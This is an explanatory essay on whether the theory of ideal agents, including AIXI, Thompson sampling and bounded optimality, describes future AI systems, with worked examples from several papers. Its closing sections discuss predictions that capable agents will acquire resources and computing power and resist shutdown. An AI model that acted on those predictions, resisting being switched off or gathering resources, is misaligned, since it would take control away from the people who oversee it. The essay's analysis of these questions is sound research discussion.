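# Does the theory of ideal agents describe future AI systems, if not present ones?

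## Ideal agents, trained networks and the reply that points to future systems

Idealized agent theory models an agent as a perfect maximizer of expected utility. Such an agent has a goal, holds probabilities about the world, and always takes the action that best serves its goal on average, given those probabilities. Economists and philosophers developed the core of the theory in the twentieth century as an account of rational choice. Its most complete formal case is AIXI, an imaginary agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. People who worry about advanced AI have used the theory to predict, for example, that an agent with almost any goal would gain from acquiring resources and keeping itself switched on.

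The AI systems companies now build are neural networks, which get their abilities from training, without anyone writing down a goal and a planning procedure. Critics of the predictions object that such networks look nothing like the agents in the theory. People often answer that this is true but doesn't matter, because the theory describes what AI systems approach as they become more capable, not present networks. This answer, the limit reply, combines several separate claims, and separating them requires some knowledge of the theory.

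### Expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella means staying dry but encumbered, which the walker values at 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home means getting wet if it rains (value 0) and walking dry and unencumbered if it does not (value 10).

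- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So the walker takes the umbrella. A second walker might rank the outcomes in the same order but value them at 4, 2 and 8. For this walker, taking the umbrella comes to 4 and leaving it comes to 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order, which raises the question of where the numbers come from.

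John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in the 1940s by deriving them from preferences. Their agent compares lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rivals to the theory, sets out their four axioms, which in plain words are these:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
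- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, a utility function can assign a number to every outcome so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperature. The proof constructs the function by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. To find the utility of an outcome in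 between, it compares that outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst. The utility is the probability of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between the two. The first walker is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and an even chance of walking free or getting wet, so carrying it has a utility of 1/2. For the second walker, the chance of walking free need only be one in three, so the utility is 1/3. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of walking free, so the first walker takes it and the second leaves it behind.

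Coherence, in this literature, means having preferences and beliefs that satisfy these axioms and those of probability theory. The theorem does not establish that a coherent agent has a utility function inside it, or that it computes anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg have all pressed this point, arguing that an agent that can be described as maximizing expected utility can also be described as not maximizing it and as holding beliefs that break the laws of probability.

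### AIXI

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. An agent in an unfamiliar world needs a way to obtain them and to plan long sequences of actions. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, proposed a formal answer to both problems.

His agent interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over its lifetime. An agent that maximized only the next reward would play chess badly, because the only reward comes with the win. If the agent knew how the environment worked, it could calculate the best action. Since it does not know, AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each a weight.

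The weights come from the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Fix a reference machine $M$, a computer that can run any program. The prior probability of seeing data that begin with the string $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{q\,:\,M(q)=x*} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where the sum runs over all the (minimal) programs $q$ whose output starts with $x$, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. This is the chance that the machine would print $x$ if coin flips supplied its program. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It is a precise form of Occam's razor: simple explanations start out ahead, and no computable explanation starts at zero.

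For an agent, the programs take the agent's actions as input and print percepts. AIXI's rule for its action in cycle $k$ is then

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1 \ldots a_m) = e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- $a$ stands for an action, $e$ for a percept and $r$ for the reward within that percept.
- $k$ is the present cycle and $m$ the last cycle of the agent's life.
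- $q$ is a program that would turn these actions into these percepts, including everything that has already happened.
- "max" selects the best action at a step, the sums over $e$ average over what the environment might return, and "arg max" picks out the action that achieves the maximum.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. It adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the past and a possible future, then multiplies the sum by the reward in that future. It then works back from the last cycle to the present, averaging over the environment's possible responses and maximizing over the agent's possible actions.

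Suppose that only two programs still fit the agent's history and that one cycle remains. In the 10-bit program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1, and in the 12-bit program, pressing the right button gives a reward of 3. Every other press gives nothing. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI presses left. This is the same calculation as the walker's, except that the probabilities come from program lengths instead of a weather forecast. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the weighted mixture of all the environments. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives a version with a discount factor, so that later rewards count for less. The construction also works without rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*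 (2025) replaces their sum with a utility function over whole histories, provided the function is continuous. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if acting for the first time at step $t$ has utility 1 − 1/$t$, it is always better to wait one more step.

AIXI is ideal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). A specialist may well beat AIXI in a single environment. Solomonoff proved that predictions from the universal prior converge on the truth whenever a computable process generates the data. Hutter pointed out that converging predictions are not enough to make behaviour converge, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally.

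No computer can run AIXI, because its sum covers infinitely many programs and no general procedure can determine what all of them would output. Hutter's computable substitute, AIXI*tl*, limits programs to length $l$ and running time $t$, and its computing time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 100 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$.

### How networks come about, and the objection

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers of a language model first train it to predict text. The network assigns probabilities to possible next words, a loss measures how little probability it gave to the actual next word, and an algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of these steps, the developers tune the model by reinforcement learning, which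 makes outputs that received high scores more likely. No one writes a utility function, a prior over environments or a search through possible futures into the network at any point. Training selects for good outputs on the training cases, and any internal arrangement that produces them will do, including memorized answers and a collection of habits that hold in some contexts but not others. The critics therefore see no reason to expect the trained network to resemble an agent that weighs every possible world and maximizes one fixed quantity.

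Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Hutter, defend AIXI theory but acknowledge a significant gap between it and current practice, and grant that it has not been the main driver of modern AI. They leave open how far tuning by reinforcement learning teaches a model to make decisions in a way that resembles AIXI's. But they point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a network's architecture together with its training procedure. A finished network should be compared with AIXI only after AIXI has had the same data. "Approaching the ideal" could therefore describe a succession of systems and of methods for making them, rather than any one network.

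### The limit reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, gave the clearest early statement of this reply in two short pages for the explanatory site Arbital. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, a later version of one of those pages on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky and Bagiński consider how likely agents powerful enough to affect humanity's survival are to have undergone strong and general optimization pressure. Optimization pressure is any process, such as training, selection, redesign or self-modification, that favours systems that achieve better results.

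Yudkowsky and Bagiński offer two arguments for the conclusion, either of which would be enough. The first is that the practical ways of producing a powerful agent involve a lot of optimization, so most powerful agents would be heavily optimized. The second is that an agent past a certain level of power will optimize itself. A system would be an exception only if neither argument applied to it. They describe how this might happen if developers used a lot of computing power to run known algorithms, then somehow stopped the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents.

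Half of that exception seems to fit the past decade, since Genewein and colleagues attribute AI's recent success to scaling up models, data and computation. The other half fits less well, because they also think it plausible that models already help produce better training data for their successors. It is also unclear what "strong and general" pressure means. A commenter on Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* asked whether "general" meant pressure along many axes, and if so which ones, and doubted that every agent powerful enough to matter would have undergone it. Training a large network certainly involves a lot of selection, but how general that selection is depends on what the developers score.

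Yudkowsky's companion page on Arbital, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, connects optimization to the theory. Incoherent preferences can lead an agent to pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it began, and optimization should tend to remove such losses where they are easy to spot. Yudkowsky claims only that such agents will appear coherent, because he accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent. He gives the example of a theorem A and a lemma B that makes A easy to prove. An agent with limited time to think may give A a modest probability, then give "A and B" a higher one because the mention of B helped it see the proof. This is incoherent, since "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone.

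Yudkowsky claims that if a violation of coherence is simple enough for a human to predict and large enough to matter, a powerful agent could also have found it and would have had reason to fix it. The standard therefore depends on the observer's computing power relative to the agent's. He also allows for exceptions. Some incoherence may be predictable but harmless, and so not worth removing. A particular kind of optimization may overlook a particular fault. There are probably mind designs to which the argument doesn't apply, and there could be a better theory of rationality that humans have not thought of. He therefore advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if the assumption of coherence is wrong. He also points out an easily missed step in the reasoning, from "nobody can predict a specific violation" to "reason about the agent as if it were coherent". He knows of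 no case where this step fails, but that is much weaker support than an argument for it would be.

The 2026 version from Google DeepMind makes a bolder claim about future systems. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of intelligence, which increasingly powerful systems can approximate from below, and argue that the theory becomes more relevant as systems improve. They suggest that training could move systems toward AIXI, because training a huge network to predict data of every sort is a resource-limited approximation of universal prediction, and AIXI is a universal predictor with planning added. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

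### Four premises

To carry conclusions from the theory over to real systems, the limit reply needs all of the following.

1. There is a definite ideal for systems to approach.
2. More capable systems do approach it.
3. The theory's conclusions hold for systems that are close to the ideal, and not just for the ideal itself.
4. The systems that matter will be that close.

A person can accept some of these premises and reject others. Someone might agree that AI systems steadily approach perfect rationality as they become more capable, yet think that the systems that transform the economy will still be far from it. Even if those systems are close to it, the theory's conclusions might not hold for them. Hutter's results concern an agent that achieves the maximum, and a system that achieves 99 per cent of it might behave quite differently. "Close" must also mean the same thing in the last two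 premises. If the conclusions hold only for systems extremely close to the ideal, the systems that matter must come that close for the argument to work.

In the published versions of this reply, Genewein and colleagues argue for a definite ideal and suggest how systems could approach it. Yudkowsky discusses the approach to the ideal and whether the agents that matter will have been through enough optimization. Neither says much about whether the conclusions hold near the ideal, beyond Yudkowsky's remark about reasoning as if the agent were coherent.

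### Three strengths of the claim

"Approaching the ideal" can also mean more than one thing. The strongest claim is that systems come to resemble the ideal agent internally, with something that functions as a utility function, something that functions as a set of probabilities, and a process that compares actions by their expected results. A weaker claim is that they come to behave as such an agent would, whatever their internal workings. Yudkowsky makes a still weaker claim, that advanced systems will lack faults that humans can foresee.

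The walker with the umbrella shows that one of these can hold without another. With values of 5, 0 and 10, maximizing expected utility means taking the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half. A walker who assigns no values and just follows the rule "take it if rain is more likely than not" behaves identically without calculating expected utility. Another walker might make the wrong decision one day in ten. Even if no observer can predict which days, this walker does not behave like the ideal and does worse as a result. Internal resemblance does not guarantee good behaviour either, because an agent can carefully compare expected results using a hopeless forecast.

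The version that the limit reply needs depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. A plan to make an AI system safe by locating and editing its goal assumes that the system resembles an ideal agent internally. A prediction that the system will resist shutdown requires only that it behave like one. If all we know is that the system has no foreseeable faults, we can conclude that it would be unwise to count on a particular blunder, such as a capable system accepting the same bad trade twice, but we can't conclude much about what the system will do instead.

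## Whether there is one ideal agent to approach

AIXI's formula depends on a reference machine, the computer whose programs supply the weights, and the theory doesn't determine which machine to use. Different machines give different priors, and therefore different agents that equally count as AIXI. The choice is a technicality if these agents end up behaving alike, but otherwise AI systems have no single ideal to approach.

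### Why the choice matters for action

For prediction, the choice of reference machine barely matters. Suppose a deterministic program produces a sequence of bits, and a predictor always bets on whichever next bit has more weight behind it. Each wrong bet eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight, but the true program is never eliminated. If it is 1,000 bits long, its weight is $2^{-1000}$, so the predictor can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence. A different universal machine can run the same program if a translator is added. If the translator takes 100 bits, the limit rises to 1,100 mistakes, which still doesn't depend on the sequence's length. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, contrast such invariance theorems for prediction with AIXI, for which they show that no invariance theorem can hold.

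A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicts, but an agent sees only what follows the action it takes. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but it can hold a false belief forever about an option it never tries, because nothing it observes tests that belief.

Leike and Hutter constructed two priors to show how much the choice of prior can matter. One, the indifference prior, is for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles and two possible actions. Its reference machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as instructions for whether to swap the agent's action in each cycle, then runs the rest of the program as usual. All sequences of instructions have equal weight, so both actions lead to the same expected future. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The result fails if the agent lives longer than the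 $m$ cycles the machine was built for.

The dogmatic prior is more troubling because it makes AIXI strictly prefer a bad policy. Suppose an agent has a habit that pays 0.5 a step, while deviating from the habit would in truth pay 1 a step, the maximum. The prior gives 99 per cent of the weight to worlds that behave normally as long as the agent keeps to its habit and pay 0 for ever once it deviates. The other 1 per cent covers the computable worlds in the usual way. Deviating therefore looks worth at most

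$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$$

and the agent sticks to the habit. As long as it does, both groups of worlds predict the same percepts, so the 99 per cent never changes, whether after ten steps or ten billion. The agent has made no error in its calculation. It correctly maximizes expected utility and gets half of what it could have had.

Leike and Hutter proved this for every computable habit. For any threshold, however small, there is a universal prior under which AIXI keeps to the habit as long as it expects the habit to earn more reward than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, an expected reward of 0.02 would be enough. In a task that rewards correct predictions, AIXI could get only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

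It is hard to say what makes a machine natural, and so hard to rule out such a machine on the grounds that nobody would choose it, though Leike and Hutter themselves call both machines unnatural. One proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but the dogmatic machine can pass this test. With a threshold of 0.01, it needs a translator of only 7 bits to run ordinary programs. In the other direction, the translator needs little more than a description of the ordinary machine, the threshold and the habit, which is short if the habit is something like "do nothing". The proposal also requires choosing a standard machine, which is the original problem. Markus Müller tried to get around this by imagining universal machines that simulate one another at random, with short translators more likely. He looked for a stable distribution over these machines,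 but none exists.

### The good enough effect

A second problem would remain even with a perfect choice of machine, and it affects every prior over the computable environments. An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every environment in that class, the value of its behaviour converges to the best value possible from its current position. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

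*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that AIXI can stop exploring too early and miss a better option for ever. In the proof, AIXI can either collect a reward of 0.5 a step or take a detour that gives no reward, and the detour is longer the later it starts. If AIXI took detours for ever, the value of its behaviour at the start of each one would eventually be close to zero, and so would its estimate of that value, since AIXI learns to predict the value of its own behaviour. But AIXI always gives at least some fixed weight to the true environment, where staying put is worth 0.5, so its estimate of the best it can achieve never falls below half of that weight. This contradiction means that AIXI must eventually stop taking detours. Suppose a second environment is identical up to that point but later changes so that the neglected option becomes worth 1. AIXI still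 never tries that option, so it falls short of the optimum by 0.5 for ever. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent stops exploring when it judges its present strategy good enough and further exploration not worthwhile.

Whether an agent's behaviour converges to the optimum depends on how wide a range of environments it has to allow for. Hutter proved that it does converge if the agent's prior covers only environments with finitely many states, all of which stay within reach whatever the agent does, and if the agent looks further ahead as time passes. Such an agent can explore everything again from scratch without losing much, because the exploration takes up a shrinking share of the future it cares about.

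Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always takes the same action. For any policy and any rival, there is a point where the two choose differently. Some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the policy's choice at that point and 0 forever after the rival's, so the rival does worse in that environment.

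AIXI is the best agent on average according to its own prior, even when that prior is dogmatic. The Legg–Hutter intelligence score also depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, meaning that it defines an ideal only after someone has chosen the reference machine.

### Agents that explore more

One natural reply is that AIXI is the wrong ideal because it explores too little. Thompson sampling is a simple alternative. The agent picks one environment at random, using its current beliefs as the probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the agent's expected shortfall from the optimum shrinks to zero in every environment of a countable class, such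 as the class of computable environments.

This deals with the dogmatic prior. Suppose for simplicity that the spare 1 per cent all belongs to the true world, in which deviating pays 1. The agent will pick that world after about a hundred picks on average, deviate from its habit and discover the higher reward. But if one of the punishing worlds is the true one, the same agent will still deviate eventually, and it will then get 0 for ever.

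Leike states the dilemma in a form that Toby Ord suggested: either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal. An agent can learn whether a trap contains treasure only by entering it. Once the agent is in the trap, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as acting optimally. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's average loss per step goes to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes and doesn't extend its planning horizon too quickly. But they give no rate of convergence, and they doubt that one is possible in such a general setting. Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on how well an agent does over any finite period, so an agent could achieve nothing for a thousand years and still be asymptotically optimal.

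Thompson sampling also isn't a better version of AIXI. Leike and colleagues describe a slot machine with one arm that reliably pays slightly less than 1 and many others, of which exactly one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. Suppose there are 100 uncertain arms, all equally likely to be the good one, and the agent has 100 pulls. If the reliable arm pays 0.99, an agent that maximizes expected reward will pull it every time and end up 1 short of the maximum. Thompson sampling tries the uncertain arms until it finds the good one, which takes about 50 pulls and loses about 50 in reward, a poor gamble by its own beliefs. So AIXI does best by its own beliefs but may never find out that they are wrong. Thompson sampling eventually does nearly as well as possible, but it makes choices that are irrational under expected-utility theory.

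Another candidate is Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent whenever it expects to learn enough. Its average shortfall over time goes to zero if its planning horizon grows slowly enough. But Leike and Hutter object that it has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### What a computer can approximate

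AIXI is uncomputable, but whether a real system can approach it depends on the kind of uncomputability. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, distinguish problems that a computer can solve in the limit from those that it can't. A computer solves a problem in the limit if it produces a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when this has happened. They argue that an ideal agent must at least be computable in the limit, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

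AIXI doesn't meet it. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Either would then be a fine choice, but the computer's estimates of the two values may keep overtaking each other, so that its provisional answer switches back and forth for ever. A near-optimal agent avoids this problem because it can settle for any action whose value is within ε of the best. Leike and Hutter proved that a computer can find such an agent in the limit for any ε above zero, even if the agent's future is infinite. (For that case they also had to change the definition of value, because Hutter's original one considered only futures in which the agent survives for ever.)

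The near-optimal agent is still uncomputable in the ordinary sense, because no program can find its action and also determine that it has finished. The difficulty comes from not knowing the environment, since a computer can compute a near-optimal policy for a known computable environment.

So uncomputability doesn't refute the first premise, but it means the target has to be the set of near-optimal agents, which may act very differently from one another. The claim that more computing power brings a system closer is also true only in a weak sense. The provisional answers are eventually right, but they could get worse for a long time first, and there is no general way to tell how long.

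Hutter's AIXI*tl* is computable, but each choice of limits on program length and running time defines a different agent. Bounded optimality is another ideal, whose definition includes the limits of a particular machine.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Nothing in the game can modify the player. Similarly, AIXI can consider worlds in which its percepts stop, which could be interpreted as death, but not worlds in which events change how it chooses. Real AI systems run on hardware that people can modify, and an ideal for such systems would presumably account for this.

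AIXI considers only worlds that a computer can simulate or approximate from below. AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of these, so its hypotheses include no world that contains AIXI, whether itself or a second one. Convergence theorems for Bayesian agents require the prior to give some weight to the truth, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. Two AIXIs playing against each other don't meet this condition. Making the agent finite isn't enough to solve the problem, because an agent that runs all of its hypotheses needs more computing power than any one of them.

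The most direct remedy is to let the agent predict its own actions in the same way as its percepts, with a single universal prior over the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and tested it on one of the simplest environments, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that, for some sequences of actions, the joint prior never reliably assigns high probability to the reward matching the action. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this for every deterministic environment. The failure also requires someone to choose the actions maliciously, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. It is unknown whether joint AIXI behaves well when it chooses its own actions.

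Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, found a more successful remedy called a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It avoids a paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. Without this randomness, a program could ask whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then do the opposite and make either answer false. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, and neither answer is false.

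If an agent and its hypotheses all have access to the same reflective oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so its prior can include worlds that contain it. Leike's thesis uses this to construct a class of environments with a grain of truth, and shows that agents using Thompson sampling over this class learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, and Wyeth and Hutter conclude that "reflective AIXI" is easier to approximate than AIXI. They consider it an excellent approach to embeddedness, but they see its unlimited computing power as one serious limitation, because it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve its own intelligence.

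In another proposal, Self-AIXI, the agent is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It looks only one step ahead and relies on its estimates of what it will do afterwards. Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is just some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

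### Which decision theory

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility constrain how an agent ranks lotteries, but they don't determine which lottery an action amounts to. That question arises when the agent is part of its world. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would bring about, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by how good the news of having chosen it would be.

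Causal and evidential reasoners usually agree, but they choose differently when two identical copies of an AI agent play the prisoner's dilemma. Say each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. Defecting then yields 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects, so the agent defects. An evidential reasoner expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so it compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. Both maximize expected utility and assign the same utilities to the outcomes, but they use different probabilities for the copy's choice.

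The copies don't have to be perfect. If the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability $q$, cooperating is worth $3q$ to an evidential reasoner and defecting is worth $5(1-q) + q$. Cooperating is better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world, which makes it a causal reasoner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops an evidential alternative, whose agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves and predict their own actions as well as their percepts. A program for a universe with two similar agents can reuse much of its code, so it is shorter than a program for a universe with two unrelated agents, and the universal prior gives the universe with similar agents more weight. The similarity might come from a shared origin, as with AI agents built on the same base model,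 or from independent solutions to the same task. With reflective oracles, the prior also gives weight to universes in which several such agents predict one another.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that these agents settle into a new kind of equilibrium. Each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how closely the others resemble it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, but embedded agents can cooperate. The paper argues that rationality requires this of an agent that is part of its world. Causal decision theorists would reply that the choice made by a copy of the agent doesn't depend on the agent's own choice, so the agent scores 2 points less by cooperating if the copy cooperates and 1 point less if it defects.

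Wyeth and Hutter found that the way joint AIXI updates also amounts to a kind of evidential decision theory. They also found that slightly changing its definition produces a mixture that seems to give some weight to both theories. Correcting AIXI's view of itself can therefore change its decision theory as a side effect.

### What the candidates share

A defender of the limit reply can accept all of this and argue that the differences don't matter. On this view, every candidate forms beliefs, updates them on evidence and chooses actions by their expected results, and the predictions about advanced AI follow from these features alone.

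The candidates form beliefs in the same way. They start with weights over a very broad class of possible worlds and update them by Bayes's rule. Their predictions about the course they actually follow become accurate if the class includes the true world. They all use predicted results to choose actions, but in different ways. AIXI averages over all its hypotheses, Thompson sampling picks one at random and plans for it, and BayesExp spends some of its time pursuing information instead of reward. Thompson sampling doesn't meet the ideal if "the ideal" means an agent that maximizes expected utility given its own beliefs.

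AIXI agents with different priors can behave very differently. Leike and Hutter's theorem on dogmatic priors implies that for any computable policy, some version of AIXI performs almost exactly as well or as badly as that policy in every environment. One such policy is to let people switch the agent off whenever they like. We therefore can't predict how a system will behave from its resemblance to AIXI unless we also know something about its prior.

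This is a worst-case result, though, and the defender can fairly point out that real AI systems don't get their priors from someone trying to sabotage them. They learn from human text, which contains plenty of evidence about options they have never tried. A system can learn that money is useful, for example, without having owned any. This seems to me a good defense of the prediction that capable agents will tend to acquire resources, because the evidence is abundant, most mistakes are recoverable, and all the candidates would probably reach much the same conclusion.

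The theory of ideal agents works less well for the prediction that future AI systems will resist being switched off. If shutdown is permanent, an agent can't try it and learn from the result, so its expectations about what follows depend on its prior and on indirect evidence. Candidate ideal agents also treat irreversible steps differently. AIXI would avoid shutdown if it expected less reward afterwards. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, meaning a state it can't leave, in case the reward there is high. If its off switch leads to such a state, it will eventually press the switch to find out.

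## Bounded optimality as the limit for finite machines

In the formal models of AIXI and its close relatives, the environment does not change while the agent computes its next action, however much calculation that takes. Real computers need time to calculate, and the world keeps changing in the meantime. An ideal that accounts for this differs from AIXI, and capable systems may approach that ideal instead.

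In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) gave a precise definition of bounded optimality, an ideal that AI researchers had discussed informally since the 1980s. They objected that the field had mostly aimed at programs that find the right answer eventually. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end will choose the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long, and it keeps searching after its clock runs out.

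The statistician I. J. Good had suggested in 1971 that a rational agent should count the cost of deliberation, so that it picks the line of thought with the best result after subtracting the time spent. But finding the best line of thought also takes computation, often more than the original problem did. Russell and Subramanian avoided this regress by comparing whole programs, since programs are what a designer controls. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

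$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

- $M$ is the machine, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the finite set of programs it can run.
- $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments, each with a probability.
- $V$ is the expected utility of what happens when $M$ runs the program $l$ in those environments.

A perfectly rational agent maximizes the same quantity, but over every possible way of turning percepts into actions, including ways that no program on $M$ can carry out in time. Restricting the choice to programs that run on $M$ guarantees that an optimum exists. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, so at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

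The definition still depends on a prior, because someone has to supply the probabilities of the environments. It also doesn't specify the internal structure of the best program. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as the designer's measure of success, which the program need not represent. A bounded-optimal agent could be a set of reflexes, so even if capable systems approach bounded optimality, they may not come to contain anything like a utility function.

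### How a faster machine changes the best program

Russell and Subramanian began with simple agents that choose from a list of decision procedures, each with a known running time and result quality. If every second of delay lowers a result's value by the same amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the value lost to its running time.

Suppose an exact method takes 10 seconds and scores 10 points, a rule of thumb takes 1 second and scores 9, and each second of delay subtracts 0.2 points.

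| | Exact method | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8 | 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 8.8 |
| Machine ten times faster | 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 9.8 | 9 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 8.98 |

The rule of thumb is the best program on the original machine, and the exact method is the best on the faster one. The exact method becomes the better program once the machine is more than 1.8 times as fast as the original. An agent that could think instantly would use the exact method and earn 10. The bounded optimum falls short of that by 1.2 on the original machine, by 0.2 on the faster one, and by only 0.002 on a machine a thousand times as fast as the original, so the limit reply is correct on this problem.

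The example also shows why a bounded agent may gain from acquiring computing power. AIXI gets nothing from a faster computer, because it is defined as having unlimited computation. In the example, a tenfold speed-up raises the best score from 8.8 to 9.8 on every problem. If the agent's environments let it get the speed-up by giving up fewer points than the speed-up will add, the best program for those environments will do so.

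Now suppose that the exact method's work doubles with each unit of problem size, such as one more stop on a delivery route, while the rule of thumb still takes a second and earns 9. A tenfold speed-up lets the exact method solve problems only about 3.3 units larger in the same time, because $2^{3.3}$ is about 10. At that larger size, the exact method again takes 10 seconds on the faster machine and scores 8, while the rule of thumb scores 8.98. Even a millionfold speed-up adds only about 20 units. A faster machine can solve more problems exactly, but there are always larger ones where a rule of thumb does better. This limit matters less for sorting, where a list ten times the length takes only slightly more than ten times as long, so a tenfold speed-up lets the machine sort a list almost ten times as long in the same time.

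Uncertain deadlines make the best program more complicated. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine in which a neural network has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives, at an unpredictable time. They assumed that slower networks read more accurately. The best program ran a series of networks, from quick to slow, and used the best answer it had when the next letter arrived. At six letters a minute, it scored about 7 per cent more than the best single network, with no extra computing power. They concluded that a bounded agent in a realistic environment would probably benefit from a variety of default behaviours that differ in sophistication.

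A collection of habits, which is what critics see in neural networks, may therefore be the best design for a finite machine with uncertain deadlines. A network could improve for a long time without looking any more like AIXI.

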